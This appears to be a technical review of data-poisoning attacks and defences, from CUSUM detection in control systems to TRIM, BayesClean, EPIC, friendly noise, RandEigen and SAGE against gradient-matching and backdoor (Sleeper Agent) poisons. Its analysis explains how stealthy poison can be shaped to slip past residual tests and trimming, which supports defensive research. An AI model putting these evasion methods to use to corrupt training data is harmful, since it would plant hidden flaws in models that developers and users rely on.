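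They then assumed an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to any threshold. By definition, such an attacker is never detected, so TPR and AUC are useless. They proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the plant per unit of time, and plotting that against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

An attacker can hold the residual at the threshold τ of a single-point test indefinitely. Under CUSUM, the attacker can push the sum up to its threshold once, and the threshold affects only this first push. After that, the residual at each step must not exceed its normal level plus the slack if the attacker is to avoid detection.

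In the plant's water tank, the attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closed the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at a real level of 1.1 metres. A single-point test prevented the overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented it while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That figure is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

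The quality of the model also affected how quickly the attack succeeded. With CUSUM running on a simple linear model of the acidity, the attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5, where the water starts to damage the plant's membranes. With the best nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. None of the models tested could prevent it.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, quantified CUSUM's advantage over the chi-squared test for linear systems. The chi-squared test is a single-point test on the squared residual scaled by its normal variation. If it has threshold α and CUSUM subtracts b at each step, the bound on the long-run error that an undetected attacker can cause is √(α/b) times as large under chi-squared as under CUSUM. In their simulated reactor, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the ratio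 was 1.28. For a system with two sensors, they state that chi-squared allows at least twice the harm, but their formula gives between 1.5 and 2.1 times for the false-alarm rates they consider. These bounds apply only to systems that settle down by themselves. In an unstable system, the error can grow without limit under either detector.

To stay under CUSUM's threshold from the start, the attacker also has to know the current sum, which depends on all the data since the last reset. Murguia and Ruths count this as a built-in advantage over single-point tests, but it largely disappears when the attack is on a stored log. SWAAP's attacker reads the whole log and has the reference model, so they could easily compute the sum.

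Control engineering also assumes that the attacker controls a sensor at every step, whereas SWAAP's attacker alters one record in ten. In the 100-point example, this difference determines whether CUSUM helps. An attacker who rewrites every target can give each a residual of 3 under the single-point test but only about 1.07 under CUSUM, so CUSUM cuts the possible harm by almost two thirds. If the attacker rewrites only every tenth target, the nine clean records in between lower the CUSUM sum by about 2.5 on average. The tenth can then have a residual of about 3.5, provided the threshold is high enough to allow the jump. The single-point test already limits the residual to 3, so adding CUSUM doesn't help the defender.

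*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) also describes attacks that evade CUSUM by switching on and off so that the cumulative sum never reaches the threshold. They work best against operators who tolerate very few false alarms, because those operators need a high threshold.

A defender can combine CUSUM with another test. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals still scatter randomly, which prevents an attacker from keeping them all on one side. This restricts the attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker's best response is to push the residual to the limit as often as possible and keep it tiny and of the opposite sign in the remaining steps.

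### Slow attacks and moving models

An attacker can also make the change smaller. Lorden's logarithmic delay holds for a fixed change, but *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker who knows γ and shrinks the change as γ grows. If the change shrinks fast enough, the average delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ, so a real alarm takes as long to arrive as a false one, within a constant factor. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) treats the same problem for continuously monitored signals.

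Standard approximations show how this works for a shift in the mean of normal data, with one false alarm per 10,000 records and a CUSUM tuned to exactly the right shift:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average delay, in records | Total shift before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 5,600 | 56 |

The total shift in the targets determines how far a regression slope moves. An attacker who shifts each target by a tenth of a standard deviation can therefore move the slope about four times as far before CUSUM raises an alarm as one who shifts each by a full standard deviation. Even smaller shifts take much longer and bring no further gain.

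How much the delay matters depends on when the company trains. If it screens a complete log before fine-tuning, an alarm on the last record is as useful as one on the first, because the company can still discard the whole log. The slowest attacker in the table would probably go undetected in a log of 5,000 records, but would move the slope by only 0.01. If the robot learns continuously, it trains on poisoned records before the sum is high enough to trigger an alarm.

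Continuous learning also lets an attacker prepare the model before damaging it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, considered an attacker who can see the current model and adapt each batch of data to it. In the accumulative phase, the attacker feeds in batches that leave accuracy intact but make the model unusually sensitive to a later trigger batch. In simulations of online and federated learning with small images, a single update on the trigger batch then caused a large drop in accuracy.

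A CUSUM on the model's accuracy would accumulate almost nothing until the model updates on the trigger batch, and by then the damage is done. A defender could instead try every batch on a copy of the model and discard the copy if its accuracy falls. This should stop the trigger batch, but the deployed model would remain sensitive to the next trigger batch.

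## Why can TRIM fail, or even make the damage worse?

A residual test or CUSUM screens the data before training, whereas TRIM drops the worst-fitting examples during training. TRIM requires an estimate of how many examples the attacker controls, but not a clean reference model. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM for linear regression, where it did much better than the other defences tested. Later attacks kept the poisoned examples close to the clean data, and in some of those experiments TRIM produced a worse model than no defence.

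### Fitting and sorting in turn

Suppose a dataset has N examples, of which n are clean, and the defender knows n but not which ones they are. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N examples under that model.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept examples stops falling.

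TRIM looks for the n examples, and the model fitted to them, that together give the lowest loss. Trying every subset would take far too long, so TRIM improves the subset and the model in turn. Neither step can raise the loss, because sorting finds the n examples that the current model fits best, and refitting finds the best model for those n. The number of subsets is finite, so the procedure has to stop. In the 2018 experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

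TRIM can stop too early. It may reach a subset and a model that neither refitting the model nor reselecting the points can improve, even though a quite different subset would fit better.

### What the error guarantee leaves out

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. Let a be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the bound is

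error on the kept clean examples ≤ (1/(1 − a)) × error of the model trained on clean data alone.

With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25.

The proof starts from the fact that the n clean examples are one of the subsets the search could have chosen, so the best subset has a loss no higher than theirs. At most a·n of its members are poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − a)n clean ones. The total squared error of those clean members can't exceed that of the whole subset, so their mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − a) times the subset's. The proof holds however the attacker made the poison and however the clean data are distributed, which is unusual for this kind of result.

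But the bound holds for the best possible subset, which TRIM may not find. It also covers only the clean examples that survive the trimming. Jagielski and colleagues argue that these should resemble the clean data as a whole if a is small, but TRIM selects them because the model fits them well, so they are not a random sample. If braking beside shelves makes up 5% of the warehouse robot's log, TRIM could discard all of it, and the bound would not cover the model's error on those stops.

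The bound is also too loose to rule out steering. In the 100-point example, where ten points are poisoned, the factor is 1.125. An error of s in the slope raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1 + s², so the bound allows a slope error of 0.35, while the attack moves the slope by only 0.1 even without a defence.

### The 2018 results

The experiments used three datasets (doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices) and added between 4% and 20% poison. In the worst case, the attacks multiplied the mean squared error by 156. With 20% poison, the median change in a patient's predicted warfarin dose was 139% under LASSO, a common form of linear regression.

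TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case and took about 0.02 seconds. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression (another common form) by 60, and using Huber regression, which reduces the weight of large residuals, more than tripled that error. So a defence other than TRIM had already made the damage worse in 2018.

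These attacks suited TRIM, which removes points with large residuals. All targets lay between 0 and 1, and most of the strongest attacks began by setting each poisoned target to whichever end of that range was further from its true value. Jagielski and colleagues' own analysis shows that each step of the attack pushes the target further from the original regression line, although they describe the poison as similar in distribution to the clean data. The defender also knew how many points the attacker had added.

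The 1% figure is reassuring about attacks meant to ruin the model, but less so about attacks meant to change it in a particular way. In the 100-point example, moving the slope by 0.1 raises the expected squared error by exactly 1%, so anyone using that standard would count a fully successful attack as harmless.

Two successors to TRIM address particular weaknesses. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger's iTRIM (2020) does not need to know the poisoned fraction. It runs TRIM with a range of guesses and looks for the point where the loss stops falling sharply. Proda (2021) changes the starting point. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it, Proda fits a model to each of many small random groups of examples, finds the examples with the lowest errors under each model, refits on those, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest error. Some groups are likely to contain no poison. Even if 40% of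 the data is poisoned, the chance that all of 143 groups of five contain poison is less than one in 100,000.

A clean group doesn't guarantee a good model, though. The loan data have 88 features, and five examples can't determine 88 coefficients. Both methods also choose examples by the size of their residuals, so both can miss poison with ordinary residuals.

### Three poisons that move the slope equally

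How well trimming works depends heavily on the kind of poison. In the 100-point example, suppose the attacker again shifts ten targets by 1 each, and the defender discards the ten points furthest from the true line. This removes about a quarter of the poisoned points and 8% of the clean ones, so roughly eight of the ten discarded points are clean. The poisoned fraction falls only from 10% to 8.5%.

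However, the discarded poisoned points are the ones that had the most influence on the slope, so trimming still removes about half of the attack's effect. TRIM is less effective because it sorts the points by a line that the poison has already tilted, instead of by the true line. The table gives the average fitted slope when the defender discards 10% of the points, calculated for a large dataset with the same proportions.

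| Poison | No defence | Sorting by the true line | TRIM with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target in 100 shifted by 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten in 100 shifted by 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Ten in 100 placed exactly 1 from the true line | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

TRIM removes all of the crude poison in the first row. In the second row, the poisoned targets keep their natural noise, and a few have residuals large enough for TRIM to remove them.

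In the last row, the attacker overwrites the targets instead of shifting them, so the poisoned targets have no noise of their own. The poisoned points are never among the ten worst-fitting points, and TRIM discards only clean ones. This raises the poisoned share of the remaining data only from 10% to 11.1%, but the attack's effect grows by about 70% because TRIM ranks points by their distance from the tilted line. The clean points furthest from that line are mostly the ones pulling it back towards the true line, so discarding them tilts it further, and the next round discards more points of the same kind.

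The feedback gets stronger with more poison. If the attacker places 24 of every 100 targets this way and the defender discards 24 points, the slope is 1.24 with no defence and about 1.55 with TRIM.

On a small dataset, TRIM can increase the total error even when it reduces the attack's effect, because discarding the worst-fitting tenth of the data makes the fitted slope less precise. With 100 points, the standard error rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. In the second row, TRIM reduces the average shift from 0.10 to 0.08, but the typical total error, which counts both the shift and the noise, rises from 0.14 to 0.16. With 10,000 points, the noise matters much less, and TRIM reduces the total error from 0.10 to 0.08.

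### SWAAP with TRIM switched on

Hu and colleagues tested TRIM on humanoid-walk, with 10% of the fine-tuning transitions poisoned and TRIM discarding 20%. They used a stealth weight of 0.9, less strict than the 0.99 used for their main result on this task. They also tested TRIM on the simpler poison that copies the goal model's predictions into the log without gradient matching. For comparison, the clean agent scores 866 ± 57.

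| Poison | Return without TRIM | Return with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| SWAAP | 521 ± 332 | 183 ± 356 |
| Goal model's predictions copied in | 727 ± 205 | 599 ± 297 |

TRIM roughly doubled the loss of return in both cases, from 345 to 683 under SWAAP and from 139 to 267 with the copied predictions.

The version of TRIM that Hu and colleagues tested differs slightly from the 2018 original. The original refits the model every round and sorts the data by the new residuals. Hu and colleagues sort by the residuals under a fixed model, the clean pretrained one. Because the log is also fixed, every round gives the same ranking, and the repetition that defines TRIM has no effect. Their version is closer to a residual test that always rejects the worst-fitting fifth of the log. They credit TRIM to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning support vector machines (a type of classifier), but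 Jagielski and colleagues present TRIM as their own method and cite that paper as work on attacks.

The change probably helps the defender in one respect, because a good fixed reference can't drift towards the poison. In the 100-point example, sorting by the true line did better than refitting in both of the harder cases. But the change also makes TRIM more likely to discard unfamiliar data. If a slippery patch makes up 15% of the robot's log and the pretrained model has never seen one, those records will have large residuals, and TRIM could remove nearly all of them with a quota of 20%. The original version would have some chance of learning about the patch as it refitted.

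These spreads are again between single episodes. Returns on this task can't be negative, so 183 ± 356 suggests that the simulated figure walks almost normally in about a fifth of the episodes and falls early in the rest. If each mean is over ten episodes, as in the planner experiments, the drop from 521 to 183 is about 2.2 standard errors and the drop from 727 to 599 is 1.1. The spreads also don't show how much the result would vary if the attack and the fine-tuning were repeated. The evidence that TRIM made things worse is therefore moderate for SWAAP and weak for the copied predictions.

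The evidence that TRIM failed to protect the agent is much stronger. With TRIM running, the return under SWAAP was about six standard errors below the clean agent's.

### Did TRIM throw out the clean data?

Hu and colleagues conjecture that the poison causes TRIM to discard clean transitions, which concentrates the poison in what remains. TRIM discards 1,000 of the 5,000 transitions. Even if all of these were clean, the poisoned fraction would rise only from 10% (500 of 5,000) to 12.5% (500 of 4,000), which limits how much the conjecture can explain.

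Without TRIM, raising the poisoned fraction to 20% gave a return of 317 ± 339, and 30% gave 242 ± 305. A straight line between the results at 10% and 20% gives a return of about 470 at 12.5%. The 183 observed with TRIM is far below that, and below even the result at 30%. The model's prediction error fits the same pattern, at 0.192 with TRIM compared with 0.18 at 20% and 0.19 at 30% without it. A higher poisoned fraction alone therefore does not explain the drop to 183, although with spreads this wide, chance could account for part of the gap.

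The poison may not have become more concentrated. In the main experiment on this task, SWAAP barely changed the log's average residual. If clean and poisoned residuals had the same distribution, TRIM would discard about 100 poisoned transitions and 900 clean ones, and the poisoned fraction would stay at 10%. TRIM would discard only clean data only if all the poisoned residuals were below the top fifth, for instance because they clustered near the average. That could happen, since the exactly placed targets in the 100-point example did something similar.

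Hu and colleagues don't report in their text or tables how many of the 1,000 discarded transitions were poisoned. That count would test the conjecture directly.

Another explanation is that TRIM discards the transitions from which the model would learn most. A transition's influence on fine-tuning grows with its residual, so the transitions that the pretrained model predicts worst have the most influence. On clean humanoid-walk data, the residuals average 0.090 with a spread of about 0.046. If they are roughly normally distributed, the largest fifth accounts for about a third of their total. If that fifth were all clean, removing it would raise the poison's share of the total influence from 10% to about 15%. This is a larger rise than the number of transitions removed would suggest, but the share is still short of 20%.

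The content of the lost transitions may also matter. A humanoid's motion is probably hardest to predict when a foot hits the ground or the body starts to tip. An agent fine-tuned mostly on easy moments could get worse at the hard ones, where a poor prediction leads to a fall. This could happen without any poison, and would help explain why TRIM also seemed to hurt the agent when the poison was the copied predictions.

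Fine-tuning on a clean log with TRIM switched on would separate the two explanations. If the return fell well below 866, TRIM would be causing much of the damage. If it stayed near 866, the poison and TRIM would have to be interacting. The study doesn't report this return in its text or tables. A run that discarded 1,000 clean transitions at random would also help, because it would produce the 12.5% concentration without removing the hard cases.

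### Stealthy poison in ordinary regression

SWAAP's result comes from one task, one discard rate and a modified TRIM. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM more broadly, on ordinary regression problems. Their attack differentiates through a shortened training run, instead of matching gradients, to estimate how the trained model responds to each poisoned point. It can change inputs as well as targets. The attacker knows the training data and the model, but not which defence the victim uses.

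The attack maximises

β × (error on validation data) − (1 − β) × (risk of detection),

where β sets how much the attacker cares about damage. At β = 1 the attacker ignores stealth, and at β = 0.1 stealth dominates, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to SWAAP's stealth weight. Both terms have to be rescaled to similar sizes. Without this, the poison jumps abruptly from obvious outliers to harmless points as β falls, with little in between.

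To measure the risk, the attack takes the regression line fitted to clean data and moves it up and down by σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. It then multiplies the poison's loss under one of these lines by its loss under the other. For a single point with residual r, the product is proportional to

(r² − σ²)²,

which is zero when the point lies exactly one standard deviation from the clean line. For a batch of points, it is zero only if they all lie at that distance on the same side. So the attack favours many points with ordinary residuals that all push the same way, much like the ten shifted targets in the 100-point example.

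The experiments covered four datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | Linear, neural network |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Linear, neural network |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | Linear |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | Linear |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the test error of an unprotected model with that of models trained using TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which filters examples by their gradients. They varied the poisoned fraction from 0% to 45% and averaged each result over ten random splits of the data. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units.

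Against the stealthiest poison, most of the defences gave a higher error than no defence. Against attackers who ignored stealth, some defences helped only when the poisoned fraction was low (below about 15%, for example). Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except appliances. It limits the influence of examples with large residuals but treats small residuals as ordinary least squares does, so poison that stays close to the line keeps its full influence. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse for neural networks than for linear models.

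These comparisons are somewhat unfair to TRIM. Some of the defences, including TRIM, must be given the fraction of points to reject in advance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it at 40% throughout because they tested poisoning fractions of up to 45%. When only 10% of the data were poisoned, TRIM had to discard at least three clean points for every poisoned one.

For a linear model with normal noise, discarding the worst-fitting 40% of clean data makes the standard errors of the coefficients nearly three times as large. On a dataset with the size and number of features of the loan data, this would raise the test error by roughly 17% even with no poison. The stealthiest poison also does the least damage to an unprotected model, so a defence that adds this much error even on clean data can easily do more harm than the attack. The result is a fair warning against setting TRIM to a high discard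 rate as a precaution, but it doesn't show that a well-calibrated TRIM would be worse than no defence.

A synthetic test avoids this problem by giving TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. The clean data follow y = 0.8x with noise of standard deviation 1.2. TRIM filtered out the poison at a poisoned fraction of 20%, but began to miss some of it above about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that with this much poison, the model moves so far towards the poisoned points that their average error is no larger than that of the clean points. Sorting by residual then removes the wrong points. In another synthetic example, limiting how extreme the poisoned values could be was enough to defeat TRIM. It rejected several clean points and no poisoned ones, and its fitted line ended up further from the true line than the one fitted without a defence.

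The 24% threshold is specific to that dataset and attack. In the 100-point example, exactly placed targets defeat TRIM at 10% poisoning, and a cruder attack might need much more.

### BayesClean and its fixed band

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not reject a set share of the data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each example a predicted value μ and also a predictive standard deviation s. The variance has two parts:

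s² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the model's parameters).

As clean data accumulate, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first settles down. Poison that doesn't follow the same pattern as the clean data makes the fit worse, which raises the estimated noise and widens the predictive band. BayesClean accepts points close to μ, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the furthest. In the experiments, it accepted points within 0.5s and rejected the flagged ones along with the rest. (The printed rule compares absolute values in a way that doesn't give a symmetric band around μ; the version here follows the description in the text.)

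BayesClean beat most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the training data was poisoned, including when the attack was stealthy, and its benefit sometimes grew as that fraction rose. At low fractions it was only competitive. In the synthetic test it still filtered the poison at 30%, where TRIM failed. DUTI, an older method that looks for the training examples with the most influence on the error over a small trusted set, also did well on every dataset except Boston house prices. It had the advantage of that trusted set, which contained 101 examples for the loan data.

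The results were weaker for neural networks. BayesClean screens the data with a linear model, whatever model the victim trains. This caught some of the poison aimed at neural networks, but some networks still performed worse with the defences than without them.

BayesClean's narrow band could make it discard more of a clean dataset than the 40% that TRIM discards, because only 38% of clean points lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction if the noise is normal. The band may also work unusually well against this particular attack, whose stealth term draws poisoned points towards a distance of one standard deviation from the clean line. That would usually put them outside the band, which extends only half as far. An attacker who knew the rule could place poisoned points inside the band and add more of them to make up for the smaller shifts. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not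 test such an attacker.

BayesClean's results give little reason to expect that it would protect a world model against an attack like SWAAP. SWAAP's main experiments poison 10% of the fine-tuning data, which is below the range where BayesClean clearly outperformed the alternatives. A linear screen would also have to predict a 512-number state, and wherever the true dynamics are far from linear, its band would be so wide that much of the poisoned data could fall inside it.

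## Which training methods have resisted gradient-matched poisons in experiments?

Residual tests and TRIM look for examples that a model fits badly, so they can miss poison that fits well. Other defences act on the gradients, the pixels of the training images, or the similarity between poisoned examples. Several have cut the success rate of gradient matching to a few per cent or less. Nearly all the experiments used image classifiers, usually with 1% of the data poisoned.

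Most of the tests also used ready-made poison, computed for a victim who trains in the ordinary way. Gradient matching is sensitive to that assumption. In *Witches' Brew*, random cropping and flipping alone stopped most attacks until the attacker accounted for them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing the learning rate or the optimiser's settings would also disrupt the attacker's calculation. A defence can therefore stop ready-made poison just by changing how the victim trains, and only an adaptive attack shows whether it protects the victim in any other way.

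### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training comes from privacy research, where it keeps a model from revealing any one person's record. At each step, the program computes every example's gradient separately, shortens any that are longer than a limit C, adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of examples in the batch:

g = (1/B) (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·z).

Here B is the batch size, z is standard normal noise and σ sets its strength.

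In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tried clipping gradients and adding noise to them as a defence against poisoning in general. They had found that poisoned examples tended to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Clipping limits the length, and noise makes it harder for several poisoned gradients to point the same way.

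The targeted attack was Poison Frogs, an older method that gradient matching later outperformed, and the victim retrained an existing model. Against a single poisoned example, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on a dataset of purchase records. On CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

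Clipping alone failed against attackers who could insert several poisoned examples at once. On the purchase records, these attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisoned examples needed rose from about one to more than five. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but enough poisoned gradients in one batch still add up. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7% but also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters.

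Differentially private training can stop gradient matching, but it lowers accuracy so much that few companies would accept the resulting model. Geiping and colleagues found in 2020 that using it to push the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports a later test with a smaller limit on pixel changes, in which the attack's success rate fell from 45% to 2% and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.7%.

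### Training on poison made to order

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks generated while it trains. Their version works on each batch as follows:

1. Split the batch at random. About three quarters of the images play the part of poison and the rest play the part of the attacker's chosen images.
2. Take the most common label in the poison group as the label that the imagined attacker wants for the other images.
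3. Run five rounds of gradient matching against the current model to alter the images in the poison group.
4. Train on both groups with all their original labels.

The model thus learns to classify the chosen images correctly even when poison in the same batch pushes it to misclassify them. The defender doesn't need trusted data or knowledge of which images a real attacker has altered.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero, but it lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours. It also worked against attacks that were not used in its training. For example, it cut MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%. When the poisoned fraction was larger, up to 10%, gradient matching regained some of its success, which grew roughly with the logarithm of the fraction.

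This is the only defence here that was tested against a gradient-matching attacker who had prepared for it, by training a model with the same defence and settings and computing the poison against that model. Geiping and colleagues also tried building the defence into the poison calculation, but this made the attack weaker. The zero success rate comes from 20 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

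Later experiments confirmed the effect and found that stronger protection reduced accuracy more. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, using a quarter of each batch as poison during training left the attack with a 35% success rate and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Using three quarters lowered the success rate to zero and accuracy by four points.

### Dropping isolated gradients

The main proposal in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* is a filter called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification). It relies on the claim that only some of the altered images make the attack succeed. These images start with different gradients and must all end up with gradients like that of the attacker's chosen image, so during training their gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor one another's.

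After a period of ordinary training, EPIC picks the most central examples of each class in gradient space, perhaps a tenth of the class. It assigns every other example to the nearest central one, then deletes any central example that has no others assigned to it. It repeats this every few passes through the data. To save time, it uses the gradient at the input to the network's last layer instead of the full gradient.

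In the original experiments on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC at its mildest setting cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2.3%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%, and training took about 40% longer. Dropping the examples with the highest loss removed mostly clean images and left the effective poison in place, a weakness TRIM shares. The EPIC paper discusses an adaptive attacker who makes poisoned images with similar gradients, so that none is isolated, but it reports no test of such an attack.

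Later tests of EPIC confirmed that it stops the attack but found a much larger loss of accuracy than the original tests had. De Gaspari and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on only 500 images, 14% of them poisoned. EPIC blocked every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 73% at its two milder settings, and to 33% or less at its strictest. They attribute the difference to the small fine-tuning set, since the original tests of fine-tuning had used all of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning a robot on one warehouse's log is closer to the later test.

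Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, counted the images that the EPIC defence deleted when training from scratch. It removed about 19,400 of 50,000 images, but only 58 of the 500 poisoned ones. Deleting that many images at random would have removed about 190 poisoned ones. The poisoned share of the training set therefore rose from 1% to 1.4%, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The 58 may have been the ones that mattered to the attack, as EPIC's designers would predict, or the defence may have worked mainly by disrupting the training run that the attacker had planned for.

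### Noise in the pixels

An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly has to find an unusual image close to the original whose gradient is very different from the original's. A further small change to the pixels can then spoil the gradient match. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) bases its defence on this weakness.

After five passes through the data, the defender looks for the largest change to each image that leaves the model's prediction almost the same. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, the defender minimises

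D(f(x + ε), f(x)) − λ‖ε‖,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions and λ rewards a larger change ε. The defender adds this fixed "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training, along with a little random noise that changes every time.

In 20 trials with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to zero, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the strongest version of training on poison generated for the purpose.

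The optimised part of the noise, called friendly noise, may not be necessary against gradient matching. Uniform random noise alone also gave a success rate of zero, with 91.6% accuracy, while friendly noise alone left the success rate at 10%. The defence was weaker against Bullseye Polytope, an attack on models that retrain only their last layer, where success fell from 100% to 35% and accuracy from 92% to 79%.

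The paper's claim that an adaptive attacker would have to consider an impossible number of noise patterns, 2ᵖ for an image with p pixels, is doubtful. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* drew one random crop in each round instead of listing every possible crop, and that was enough. An attacker could sample noise in the same way. The resulting poison might be weaker, but nobody has reported the experiment.

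Strong data augmentation, such as blending images or blanking out patches, did little against Sleeper Agent, which uses gradient matching to plant a hidden trigger. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* reports that augmentation lowered the attack's success rate only from 83% to 70%, while friendly noise lowered it to about 22%.

### Filtering the gradients in each batch

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average of a batch's gradients with one that a few corrupted gradients can't move far. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, RandEigen. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and randomly removes gradients, with a higher chance of removing those further out along that direction. It repeats this until a convergence check is met, then averages the rest.

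Older filters of this kind were too slow for large models because they worked with every pair of parameters. RandEigen first compresses the gradients by random projection, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. It also needs no threshold computed from clean data.

RandEigen reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 87.0% to 4.2% on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1%, the smallest drop of any defence here. Lee and colleagues say only that the poisoned fraction was below 5%. MNIST is an easy dataset, so it is hard to predict from this result how well RandEigen would work on CIFAR-10.

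Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments concern federated learning, in which many participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. In this setting they tested HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat robust aggregation. With a fifth of the participants malicious, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 93.4% with RandEigen but fell to about 10% with two older filters. However, HiDRA exploits fixed thresholds in the older filters that RandEigen doesn't have, so it wasn't tailored to RandEigen. Lee and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive version of gradient matching.

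RandEigen works when poisoned gradients are outliers. To illustrate this for gradient matching, Lee and colleagues use gradients from the first training step, but gradients from later steps may look different. They also warn that an attack might reach its goal by biasing each step only slightly. An attack on a regression model can do this.

### Two confirmed poisons

Most defences that use trusted data assume a set of examples known to be clean. Han and colleagues add a few known to be poisoned. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender has only 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each class) and two are poisoned.

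That is far too little data to train a detector. Instead, SAGE trains a network on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. It then gives each training image the score

score = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ).

The sums run over the verified images. simⱼ is the similarity between the training image and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

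With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by gradient matching, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted fewer than 900 images in total. It reduced the attack's success rate to 5% or less, from between 75% and 100% depending on how much the attack could change the pixels. Accuracy fell from 95% to about 90%.

That loss of accuracy is surprising, because SAGE deleted less than 2% of the data. Deep k-NN, another defence in the same comparison, deleted about 205 images and lost as much accuracy. It caught 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Something other than the deletions, perhaps a difference in training settings, seems to have lowered both accuracy and attack success in the defended runs. The detection counts are therefore better evidence for SAGE than the success rates. The same doubt applies to the retest of EPIC.

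Finding two poisoned images may also be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of images with this kind of subtle alteration. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 images to find two, and one who misses 86% would have to check about 1,400. SAGE also depends on the remaining poison resembling the confirmed examples. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though somewhat weaker, but they leave testing this to future work.

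### Repair after training

If a company discovers the poison only after training, the sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without the poisoned examples. Unlearning methods try to remove it with less computation, usually by adjusting the finished model so that it resembles one that never saw those examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that practical unlearning methods did not remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers or language models, even when allowed a large amount of computation.

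Other repair methods look for a hidden trigger or prune neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Looking for a trigger wouldn't help against basic gradient matching, which doesn't use one. Geiping and colleagues note that an adaptive attacker can evade pruning by making poison that activates the same neurons as clean data, and that fine-tuning a pruned model to restore its performance takes a lot of trustworthy data.

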